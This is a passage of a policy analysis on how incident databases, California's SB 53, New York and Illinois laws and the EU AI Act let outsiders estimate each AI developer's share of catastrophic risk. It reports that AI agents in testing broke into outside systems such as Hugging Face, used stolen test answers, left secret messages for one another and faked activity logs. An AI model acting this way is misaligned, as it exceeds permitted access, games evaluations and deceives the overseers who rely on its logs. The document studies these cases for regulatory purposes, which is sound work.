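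So the summer's disclosures show that several developers have the same problem and that searches for it increased sharply, but they don't show which developer has the most incidents. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and published what it found, so on a simple count it could look worse than a company that searched a few thousand.

### What incident databases count

Public databases let people count incidents without following the news. The AI Incident Database takes submissions and groups published reports about the same event under one number. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that draws on news coverage and uses AI to write its summaries. Both depend mostly on information that is already public, so they usually miss incidents that were never disclosed. They are also more likely to miss incidents at lesser-known companies,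 because journalists write more about famous ones.

The dates in these entries can mislead, as the Meta case shows. The AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* page lists it as incident 1649, with three reports, and dates it 5 August, the day Meta confirmed it. The break-in must have happened earlier. If the database dated Anthropic's January incident the same way, that incident would appear at least seven months late, and a chart of incidents over time would mainly show when companies acknowledged them.

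The OECD's monitor has two entries for the same Meta event. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) mentions changes to the victim's systems, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says that no damage occurred. The break-ins by Anthropic's models at three organisations share a single entry, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), dated a month after the company disclosed them. Meta therefore accounts for two of these three entries but only one of the four break-ins they cover.

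Even after merging duplicates, a user has to decide what counts as one incident. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven test runs. AISI listed 19 unauthorised actions in 10 runs but warns that these were not 19 separate incidents, because most came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

Assessments of an incident's cause and severity can also change after it is recorded. On 30 July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what they believed. A database that copied the July explanation would now list the wrong cause.

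### From counts to rates

Even a complete count of incidents would not show how often each developer's models cause them per task. Suppose developer C's models carry out a billion tasks a year and cause ten incidents, while D's carry out ten million and cause one. C has 91% of the incidents, but D's models are ten times as dangerous per task. If all eleven incidents are equally serious, 91% is the correct figure for C's share of the harm so far, because a share measures each developer's total contribution. But that figure doesn't show that C is careless or that its share will stay the same. If D grows to C's current size at the same incident rate, and C's incidents stay at ten a year, D's models will cause 100 incidents a year, or 91% of the total.

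To calculate a rate, outsiders need to know how much each developer's models did, which the databases don't record. AISI's report is a rare one that gives the total number of runs and the number of runs for each of the two models that misbehaved.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Rate | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
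| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

This comparison largely avoids disclosure bias, because one organisation searched every run and published the results for every model. AISI was probably about as likely to detect an incident involving Anthropic's model as one involving OpenAI's. But the runs affected one another. Agents used accounts that earlier agents had left behind, and the OpenAI model used an access token that another lab's agent had left in public. Nine runs are therefore weaker evidence against Mythos 5 than nine independent failures would be.

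The rates also apply only to this test. Anthropic's first review found incidents in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, while Mythos 5 misbehaved in about one in five of AISI's runs. Much of the difference must come from the test conditions. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made it look as if the task could be done only by breaking the rules. A developer whose models take many tests of this kind will have more incidents than one whose models take few, even if the models are equally safe.

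Irregular could offer a better comparison, since it tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It has published only an overall figure, fewer than one incident in 10,000 advanced simulations. If it published the numbers of simulations and incidents for each developer, outsiders could compare the three companies' rates on the same tests, with the same people looking for failures.

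## What the laws of California, New York and Illinois reveal

California has required AI developers to report some kinds of incidents since 1 January 2026, yet the public learned of the July break-ins from companies, a victim and the press. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, also makes developers publish some facts about their models and send others only to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters. It does not cover most of the amounts needed to estimate a developer's share of catastrophic risk.

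| Input | What becomes public | What Cal OES also receives |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | No figure | No figure |
| Released models | A report at release; large developers add summaries of risk assessments | Nothing more |
| Unreleased models and internal deployment | General policies of large developers | Summaries of large developers' risk assessments |
| Users and usage | No figure | No figure |
| Incidents | Anonymised information in a yearly report to the legislature, from 2027 | Individual reports of incidents in four categories |

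### A compute threshold without a compute figure

SB 53 covers developers that have started a training run meant to use more than 10^26 operations, as well as those that have finished one. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A frontier developer is *large* if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, so Google's revenue is enough to make Google DeepMind large.

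Developers don't have to publish how much compute they used, or even tell the state. If a company publishes a safety framework because SB 53 requires it, outsiders can infer that it has passed 10^26 operations or is about to, but not how far beyond that it has gone or will go. The leading developers can easily reach this threshold. At 25% utilisation, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 112 million H100-hours. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of roughly 900,000 H100s for research, enough to finish such a run in about five days.

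If outsiders know only that two developers have each passed the threshold, either one's share of their combined training compute could be anything from nearly zero to nearly 100%. Even if other evidence showed that neither had used more than 10^27 operations, the range would be 9% to 91%.

Outsiders also can't always tell which developers have passed the threshold. SB 53 sets up no public register of the developers it covers, and a company below the threshold can publish a framework voluntarily, so publishing one doesn't show that a company is covered. The legislature seems to have foreseen this problem. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, and it must consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered.

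The revenue test also means that a new company with plenty of investors but no sales could train a model as large as any of OpenAI's without becoming a large frontier developer. It would have to report critical safety incidents, but it wouldn't have to publish a framework or send the state anything about internal use. If it never released the model, the public might never learn that the company was adding to the total risk.

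### What developers must publish

A large developer's framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerously capable, protects unreleased models' weights (the numbers that make up a model), and manages the risk that a model used internally gets around human oversight. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

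A framework describes methods, so a company can explain in detail how it would decide whether to use a powerful model internally without saying whether it has one. Companies can also choose different methods, because the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. If one company says its model has reached its own "high" level for hacking and another says its model is still at level 2, the labels don't show which model is more dangerous.

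Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The report must state the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. Those results are the most useful information SB 53 makes public for calculating shares based on each developer's most capable model, although they still need to be put on a common scale.

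The duty begins only when a developer *deploys* a model, meaning that it makes the model available to someone outside the company. Giving it to an outsider mainly to develop or test it doesn't count. Three models from 2026 show what this leaves out:

- Anthropic probably deployed Claude Mythos Preview in the legal sense only when it announced access for selected partners. The law therefore required no transparency report during the six weeks of internal use before that.
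- OpenAI never meant to release the research prototype that helped break into Hugging Face. A model that stays inside the company never needs a transparency report.
- OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts made an unreleased model's results public, but not the model, so publishing them did not trigger the duty.

Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must keep the full version for five years and describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. Outsiders then at least know that something is missing. A company can leave out facts the law never required without marking a redaction or explaining the omission.

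SB 53 makes the published statements somewhat more believable. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. Outsiders may still learn little from a true statement. For example, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled its pace of research, when its private estimate was a speedup of just under two times.

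### What only the state receives

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The state could learn from these summaries about models that the public has never heard of, but the law does not require developers to report how many models they use, what work the models do or how much inference that takes. Unless several developers volunteer such figures in the same form, Cal OES can't calculate shares based on internal deployment either.

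A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police instead of Cal OES. The reporting form has to cover only the incident's date, why it qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether it involved internal use. Cal OES's webpage *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* has a confidential portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries, which members of the public can also use to report incidents.

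The California Public Records Act normally lets anyone request documents that a state agency holds, but SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments. The legislature reasoned that releasing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold details of a security flaw that someone could still exploit, but a much weaker reason to withhold the number of incidents each company reported in a year.

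Cal OES and the state attorney general may pass incident reports on to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. The law gives no similar permission for internal-use summaries. Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some state laws restrict the sharing of this information, since the federal government would usually be the one to act on a threat to national security.

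### Why the yearly reports can't give each developer's share

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must report every year to the legislature and the governor on the incidents it has reviewed, in anonymised, aggregated form. Suppose the first report covers ten incidents. Any one developer could have caused anywhere from none to all of them, a share of zero to 100%. If Cal OES also disclosed that five developers were involved, outsiders could work out that each of the five had caused between one and six incidents, a share of 10% to 60%, but they still wouldn't know which developers those were.

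The total becomes useful if a developer publishes its own number. If a developer says it reported two of the ten incidents, its share of reported incidents is 20%. But this share would still suffer from disclosure bias. Because the totals are anonymous, outsiders can't see which company reported what, so they can't try to correct for differences in how hard each one looked.

### Which incidents count

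SB 53 defines a *critical safety incident* as any one of the following:

- **Compromised weights:** someone accesses, changes or takes a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control:** the loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

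A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

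Three of the four categories require actual harm. If thieves copied the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under this definition. It also would not have to report a model that escaped onto the internet, unless the escape injured someone or met the conditions for deception. SB 53's whistleblower protections use a broader definition, in which property damage from compromised weights is enough.

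### Testing the July break-in

Arnold and Llerena compared these categories with what was known in July about the break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in had injured nobody and caused limited financial damage, so only the deception category could apply. An incident has to meet every part of that category.

The definition requires that the models used deception against OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena thought the models might have done so by getting around OpenAI's restrictions and trying to pass its test with stolen answers. But the models might instead have been using every available means to solve the task, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide it. The evidence of deception has since become stronger. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that METR's investigation found the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs.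 If OpenAI relied on those logs to monitor the agents, their conduct probably meets this part of the definition.

The deception also had to happen outside an evaluation designed to produce "this behavior", which means deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking skill on set tasks in a closed environment. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena's view that the exclusion arguably doesn't apply fits the text better.

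Finally, the incident had to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest part to meet. Most improvements in AI capability make a catastrophe somewhat more possible, and the actual damage was far below 50 deaths or $1 billion. But the models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk. The law also requires only that the incident show greater risk, not that it came close to causing a catastrophe. A developer could reasonably argue either side, so this is a poor test of whether it must report an incident to the state.

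The state decided that the break-in didn't qualify. Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. The state reached this view before much of the evidence was public, as OpenAI published its technical report sixteen days after the hearing. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Mission Local also reports that SB 53 didn't cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, or one in May, revealed by Reuters, in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website.

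If developers apply the definition as the state did, the first yearly report could list no incidents, despite the known break-ins. Every developer's share would then be zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

Even if the break-in had qualified, the public might not have learned of it any sooner, because the report would have gone to Cal OES in confidence. The report would have been due within 15 days of OpenAI discovering the incident, but its staff learned about it in stages. If the 15 days began when they first saw the secret message board, around 26 May, the deadline would have been 10 June. If they began on 21 July, when OpenAI confirmed its models' role, the deadline would have been 5 August, two weeks after the company voluntarily told the public.

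### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident exactly as California's law does, according to Arnold and Llerena, so the July break-in raises the same doubts under all three laws. The shared definition makes the states' records easier to compare, but their totals shouldn't be added, because a developer may have to report the same incident to more than one state.

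Illinois goes further on verification. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, writes that the Illinois law requires independent verification of key disclosures, while New York's mainly shows that other states can adopt California's approach. Lehane is OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and OpenAI wants states to pass similar laws. Independent verification could make some of what developers publish more trustworthy, but confirming that a company followed its framework doesn't measure how much compute it used or how much work its models did.

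The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compared the three laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026). The paper describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable case for laws meant to hold each company to its own commitments. But comparing companies requires standard measurements, and a law that lets each developer choose its own tests doesn't produce them.

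### Enforcement so far

Only California's attorney general can sue for civil penalties under SB 53, and only against large developers, for up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about $2 million an hour, so the largest fine for one violation equals about half an hour of that spending. The publicity might hurt a company more than the fine.

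Proving a violation is also difficult. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This has largely been true in the first year. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the OpenAI break-in, but only after Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed the incident.

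*Trust but Verify* (2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace with Scott Singer as lead writer, takes a more favourable view. It describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies gain the power to verify their claims. Much will depend on early choices, such as which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials sort through incident reports.

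So far, SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. Under the law, Cal OES receives documents from companies but has no power of its own to inspect their records or demand their test results. *Trust but Verify* concludes that California needs stronger capacity to evaluate AI and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of its writers has since joined Cal OES and another Anthropic, so some of the paper's ideas may influence both the regulator and a company it oversees.

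### Proposals to change the law

OpenAI did not support SB 53 until the governor had signed it, but on 21 August it became the first major AI company to ask for changes to the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, by which OpenAI means conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

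Arnold and Llerena would go further. They would require reports of stolen models and loss of control even if nobody was harmed, and of anything unexpected that shows a dangerous capability or a failure of safety or security. The difference matters most for early warnings:

| Event | Current definition | OpenAI's proposal | Arnold and Llerena's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents use a secret message board inside OpenAI | Doubtful | No, because no third party is involved | Probably |
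| Models break into Hugging Face | No, in the state's view | Yes | Yes |
| Someone steals a model's weights without injuring anyone | No | No | Yes |

OpenAI's proposal would have covered the break-in, but probably not the message board that its staff had noticed weeks earlier. The broader proposal would probably also cover many less serious events. Arnold and Llerena suggest giving companies more time to report many of these. If a quick report would interfere with containing an incident, the company could send a simple notice first and a fuller report later. They also want agencies to have the power to adjust the rules and investigate. A regulator who could ask how a company detected an incident, and how many similar ones it had seen, could begin to correct for disclosure bias.

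In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to recommend changes. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked them to consider defining critical safety incidents to include a range of loss-of-control events, such as those developers had recently disclosed. It also asked whether independent organisations should verify the companies' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments.

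The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they include expanded incident reporting, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and state power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. Testing during training would regularly inform someone outside the company about unreleased models, which SB 53 does not do. The state would learn more from expanded incident reporting, but the public would learn little about individual developers unless lawmakers also changed the records exemption.

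Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). But California laws usually take effect in the January after they pass, and an urgent bill can take effect sooner only with a two-thirds vote (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). Without that vote, a law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028.

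### Federal pre-emption

A valid US federal law can override, or *pre-empt*, a state law on the same subject. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Mission Local reported that, as of September, the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI.

The federal government has nevertheless opposed state regulation. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, as The Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026) reports. Moses lists California's laws among the task force's targets. Meanwhile, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a consensus is emerging across the states around published safety frameworks. OpenAI hopes that matching state laws will become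 the basis for a national one.

A national reporting system could be better for estimating risk shares, because one agency would receive every American developer's reports in the same form. But it could leave California with less information. SB 53 lets Cal OES accept a federal reporting system in place of its own if the federal rules are at least roughly as strict, even if they don't require companies to report to California. A developer that chose the federal system could stop reporting incidents to Cal OES, and California's yearly total would omit them.

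## What the EU AI Act reveals

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to record several figures that California's SB 53 does not, including the compute used to train each model. Developers send most of these records only to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, or keep them until the office asks.

### Two tiers of model

The duties apply to *general-purpose* models, which can perform many tasks and fit into many products. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the rule of thumb is that a model counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. But a model that can only transcribe speech doesn't count, however much compute its training took.

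Models with *systemic risk* form a higher tier. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists their developers' extra duties, which include notifying the Commission, assessing and reducing risks, and reporting incidents. Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. The total includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. OpenAI's research chips at the end of 2025 could have done that much computation in about half a day. A developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in the higher tier despite its compute, and the Commission can add a model that falls below the threshold.

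Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold of 10^25 FLOP or learning that they will pass it. Under the guidelines, they should estimate a model's compute before the main training run starts, so the AI Office may learn of a model months before its developer finishes it. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models, as long as the list doesn't reveal trade secrets. The list can settle many cases in which Epoch AI couldn't tell whether a model had passed the threshold, but it doesn't show how far above the threshold each model is.

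### Training compute and energy

Article 53 requires developers to keep technical documentation on every general-purpose model, apart from some open-source models in the lower tier. Under Annex XI, this documentation must include the compute and time used for training and the model's energy consumption. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, part of a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, turns these requirements into a form and applies to both tiers.

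The level of detail in the form depends on who receives it. Developers give the AI Office their training compute to at least two significant figures, such as 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but give national authorities only the order of magnitude. The form also includes the energy used in training, in megawatt-hours, and the compute the model needs for a sample task. Companies that build products on the model don't receive the compute or energy figures. Even the AI Office receives the form only on request.

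Suppose three developers' largest models took 2.4, 1.2 and 0.4 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The AI Office can calculate that the first developer's share of this compute is 60%. The Commission's guidelines accept estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30%, so the true share could be between 45% and 74%. A national authority that knows only the order of magnitude of each figure could place the share only between 8% and 90%. If outsiders know only that all three models passed 10^25 FLOP, the first developer's share could be almost anything.

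Training compute is only part of a company's total compute. The form covers one model at a time, so its compute and energy figures leave out most experiments, failed runs and the compute used to serve customers. At OpenAI in 2024, final training runs took only about a tenth of the spending on research compute. Under Article 91, the AI Office can request additional information only if it needs it to assess whether a company complies with the Act, so it would have to justify a question about a company's whole fleet of chips on those grounds.

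The AI Office has one large advantage over an American state in estimating the denominator, the total risk from all developers. The Act covers every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, so the office can ask Chinese and American developers the same questions.

### What developers do with their own models

The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Under Measure 7.1, a developer must give the AI Office a Model Report that describes how people have used the model and how the developer expects them to use it. These uses explicitly include developing, overseeing or evaluating other models, which covers much of what Charnock and colleagues call privileged tasks. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* adds that the report must specify how the developer intends the model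 to behave. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish such specifications.

To estimate a developer's share of risk, though, the AI Office would need numbers as well as descriptions. Measure 7.1 doesn't cover how much internal inference the model does, how long it works without supervision or how many copies run at once, so the office would have to request those figures separately.

The report is also due only when the model goes on the EU market. If a company uses a model internally for six months before release, the AI Office may not receive a description of that use until the release. After release, developers of the most capable models generally have to update their reports at least every six months.

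Developers must also send the AI Office an unredacted safety framework within five business days of confirming it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires the framework to estimate when the developer will have a model in a higher risk tier than any of its existing ones. The regulator could learn from these forecasts which company expects to build a more dangerous model soon. But each company defines its own tiers, and the forecast can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, so forecasts from different companies may not be comparable.

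### Serious incidents

Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, where appropriate, to national authorities, as Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56) — General-purpose AI models* sets out. The Act defines a serious incident by its harm: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code adds deadlines, which run from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

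| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A developer can report a serious incident before it understands the cause. The first report should contain what the developer knows and note what is missing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Later reports add a fuller analysis of the cause and any connected patterns, such as near misses. The AI Office could use this information to start correcting for disclosure bias.

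Unlike the California definition, the Code covers the theft of a model's weights even if nobody is injured. However, the Act's own definition doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, so a company that hasn't signed the Code could argue that it needn't report a theft that caused no other harm.

The July break-in at Hugging Face fits the Code's second category. OpenAI confirmed its models' role on 21 July, so a first report would have been due by 26 July. California's law would have allowed ten more days if the incident had qualified there. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI did disclose it to the AI Office, but Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post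 (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

OpenAI did not file a formal report about another incident. In September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted the software registry RubyGems in May. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm any attempt to exploit security flaws. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* points out that the law is unclear about how severe an incident must be, and suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious" narrowly. If other developers read it more broadly, the difference adds to disclosure bias.

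Outsiders can't establish how many reports OpenAI has filed. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission confirmed a report about a German-language wiki that OpenAI's agents had used as a message board. Eleven days after that confirmation, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident. One of them may be counting an informal notice that the other leaves out. OpenAI therefore reported either one or two of these three incidents. If a rival had reported two, OpenAI's share of the two companies' reports would be either 33% or 50%.

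### Confidential files and public summaries

Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to keep trade secrets and other sensitive information confidential. The Code applies the same rule to everything developers send to the AI Office under its safety chapter. The 60 independent experts on the Act's Scientific Panel, which advises the AI Office, have also signed confidentiality declarations, according to the European Commission. Anyone can request documents under the EU's public access law, but the Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest.

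Under these rules, the AI Office could know a developer's share of training compute without the public knowing it. The rules probably allow the office to publish totals, such as the combined training compute of all systemic-risk models, but the Act doesn't require it to. The Act also has no equivalent of California's yearly anonymised report on incidents.

The public receives a summary of each developer's training data. The official template gives the amount of text in broad ranges, the highest being "more than 10 trillion tokens". That isn't enough to estimate training compute, because the summary doesn't disclose the number of parameters. Many developers have published very little or nothing, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

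Under the Code, developers of systemic-risk models also publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, but only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove commercially sensitive information and details that would weaken their safeguards. In the summary of a Model Report, they have to describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards in general terms, but they don't have to include how much compute the model took or what they use it for internally.

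### Models that never reach the market

Most of these duties apply to a model once its developer places it on the EU market, meaning that the developer first supplies it there for distribution or use as part of its business. Selling access through an app or over the internet counts. It is unclear whether the duties apply to a model that only the developer's own staff use, because the law was not written with that case in mind and several of its provisions support different answers. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls the question open.

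The case against covering such a model starts with the main text of the Act. Article 2 applies the Act to developers that place general-purpose models on the market. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exception. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, adds that the duties should not apply when a developer uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A model that runs in an American data centre for staff in San Francisco also has little obvious connection with the EU market.

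Supporters of coverage can cite the same recital. If a developer uses a model to generate a product's training data or test its safety, a regulator can argue that this use is essential for providing the product. The Commission's guidelines treat internal use of this kind as a way of placing a model on the market. The recital also states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", and Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. But a recital can only help interpret a law's articles, and Article 55 applies only to companies that already count as providers of a model with systemic risk.

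*AI Behind Closed Doors* argues instead that the Act refers to internal deployment when it covers "putting into service", which includes supplying an AI system for one's own use. This argument is stronger for a finished system, such as an internal coding tool, than for the model inside it, because Article 2 uses the phrase only for systems. Recital 97 partly extends the argument to models by treating a developer's own model as placed on the market once the developer puts a system containing it into service. The system would still have to be in service in the EU.

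The guidelines give a firmer basis for covering some unreleased models. They treat everything a developer builds from the same main training run as one model, from the start of that run onwards. If a company releases one version and keeps a stronger version of the same model for its researchers, the duties could therefore apply to both. It remains doubtful that the duties would cover a model from a separate training run that the company never sells. Companies could have good reasons for keeping such a model internal, but if they do so for years, the AI Office might never receive a Model Report on it.

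The summer's incidents have made it urgent to settle how far the Act covers models in testing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had accessed three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. Legal experts quoted in the press doubt how far the EU's powers extend to models in testing, and some argue that the research exemption puts tests out of reach (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). But *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the law because it stays in-house. The research exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but this exception was meant for planned trials, and it isn't clear that an unplanned escape from a closed test qualifies.

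The Act probably covers an unreleased version of a model that is already on the EU market, but probably not a wholly separate model that a company uses only for research in the United States. Until the Commission or a court settles the cases in between, developers can disagree in good faith about what they have to report. The AI Office would then receive less information about a company that doesn't release its best models than about one that releases them quickly. The public also can't easily tell which models are covered. Cornelißen notes that the Commission declined to say which versions of the models are available in the EU.

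### Who signed the Code

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the whole Code in the summer of 2025. SpaceXAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and the initial list included none of the leading Chinese developers.

Companies must obey the Act whether or not they signed the Code. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that those that didn't sign can show compliance by other suitable means. SpaceXAI has to document its training compute under Annex XI, but it hasn't promised to use the Code's form. Meta hasn't promised to describe its internal use as Measure 7.1 requires. The AI Office may therefore have comparable descriptions of internal use from four of the five American developers in Epoch AI's estimates, and would have to request Meta's.

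### The AI Office's powers so far

The duties for general-purpose models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It didn't postpone the duties for general-purpose models, as Cornelißen points out.

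The Commission can now demand documents, test models, order a developer to reduce risks and withdraw a model from the EU market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $100 billion could be fined up to $3 billion, which is 3,000 times California's maximum for a single violation. Companies also risk fines for false, incomplete or misleading answers, which makes the AI Office's figures more credible than voluntary statements.

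The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests to developers of the most advanced models covered security, access for outside evaluators and monitoring of how people use the models. The answers could help the AI Office compare safeguards, but the topics Virkkunen named don't include total compute or the amount of internal use.

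By October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin, citing the same report, adds that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Cornelißen reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency had meanwhile gained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. European officials may therefore soon know much more about these two companies than about their competitors, which is useful for an investigation but not enough to estimate a developer's share of catastrophic risk.

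| Input | What the EU regulator can see | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Each model's training compute, training time and energy, on request; a company's total compute only if the AI Office needs it to assess compliance | Which models the Commission lists as having systemic risk; a broad range for the amount of training text |
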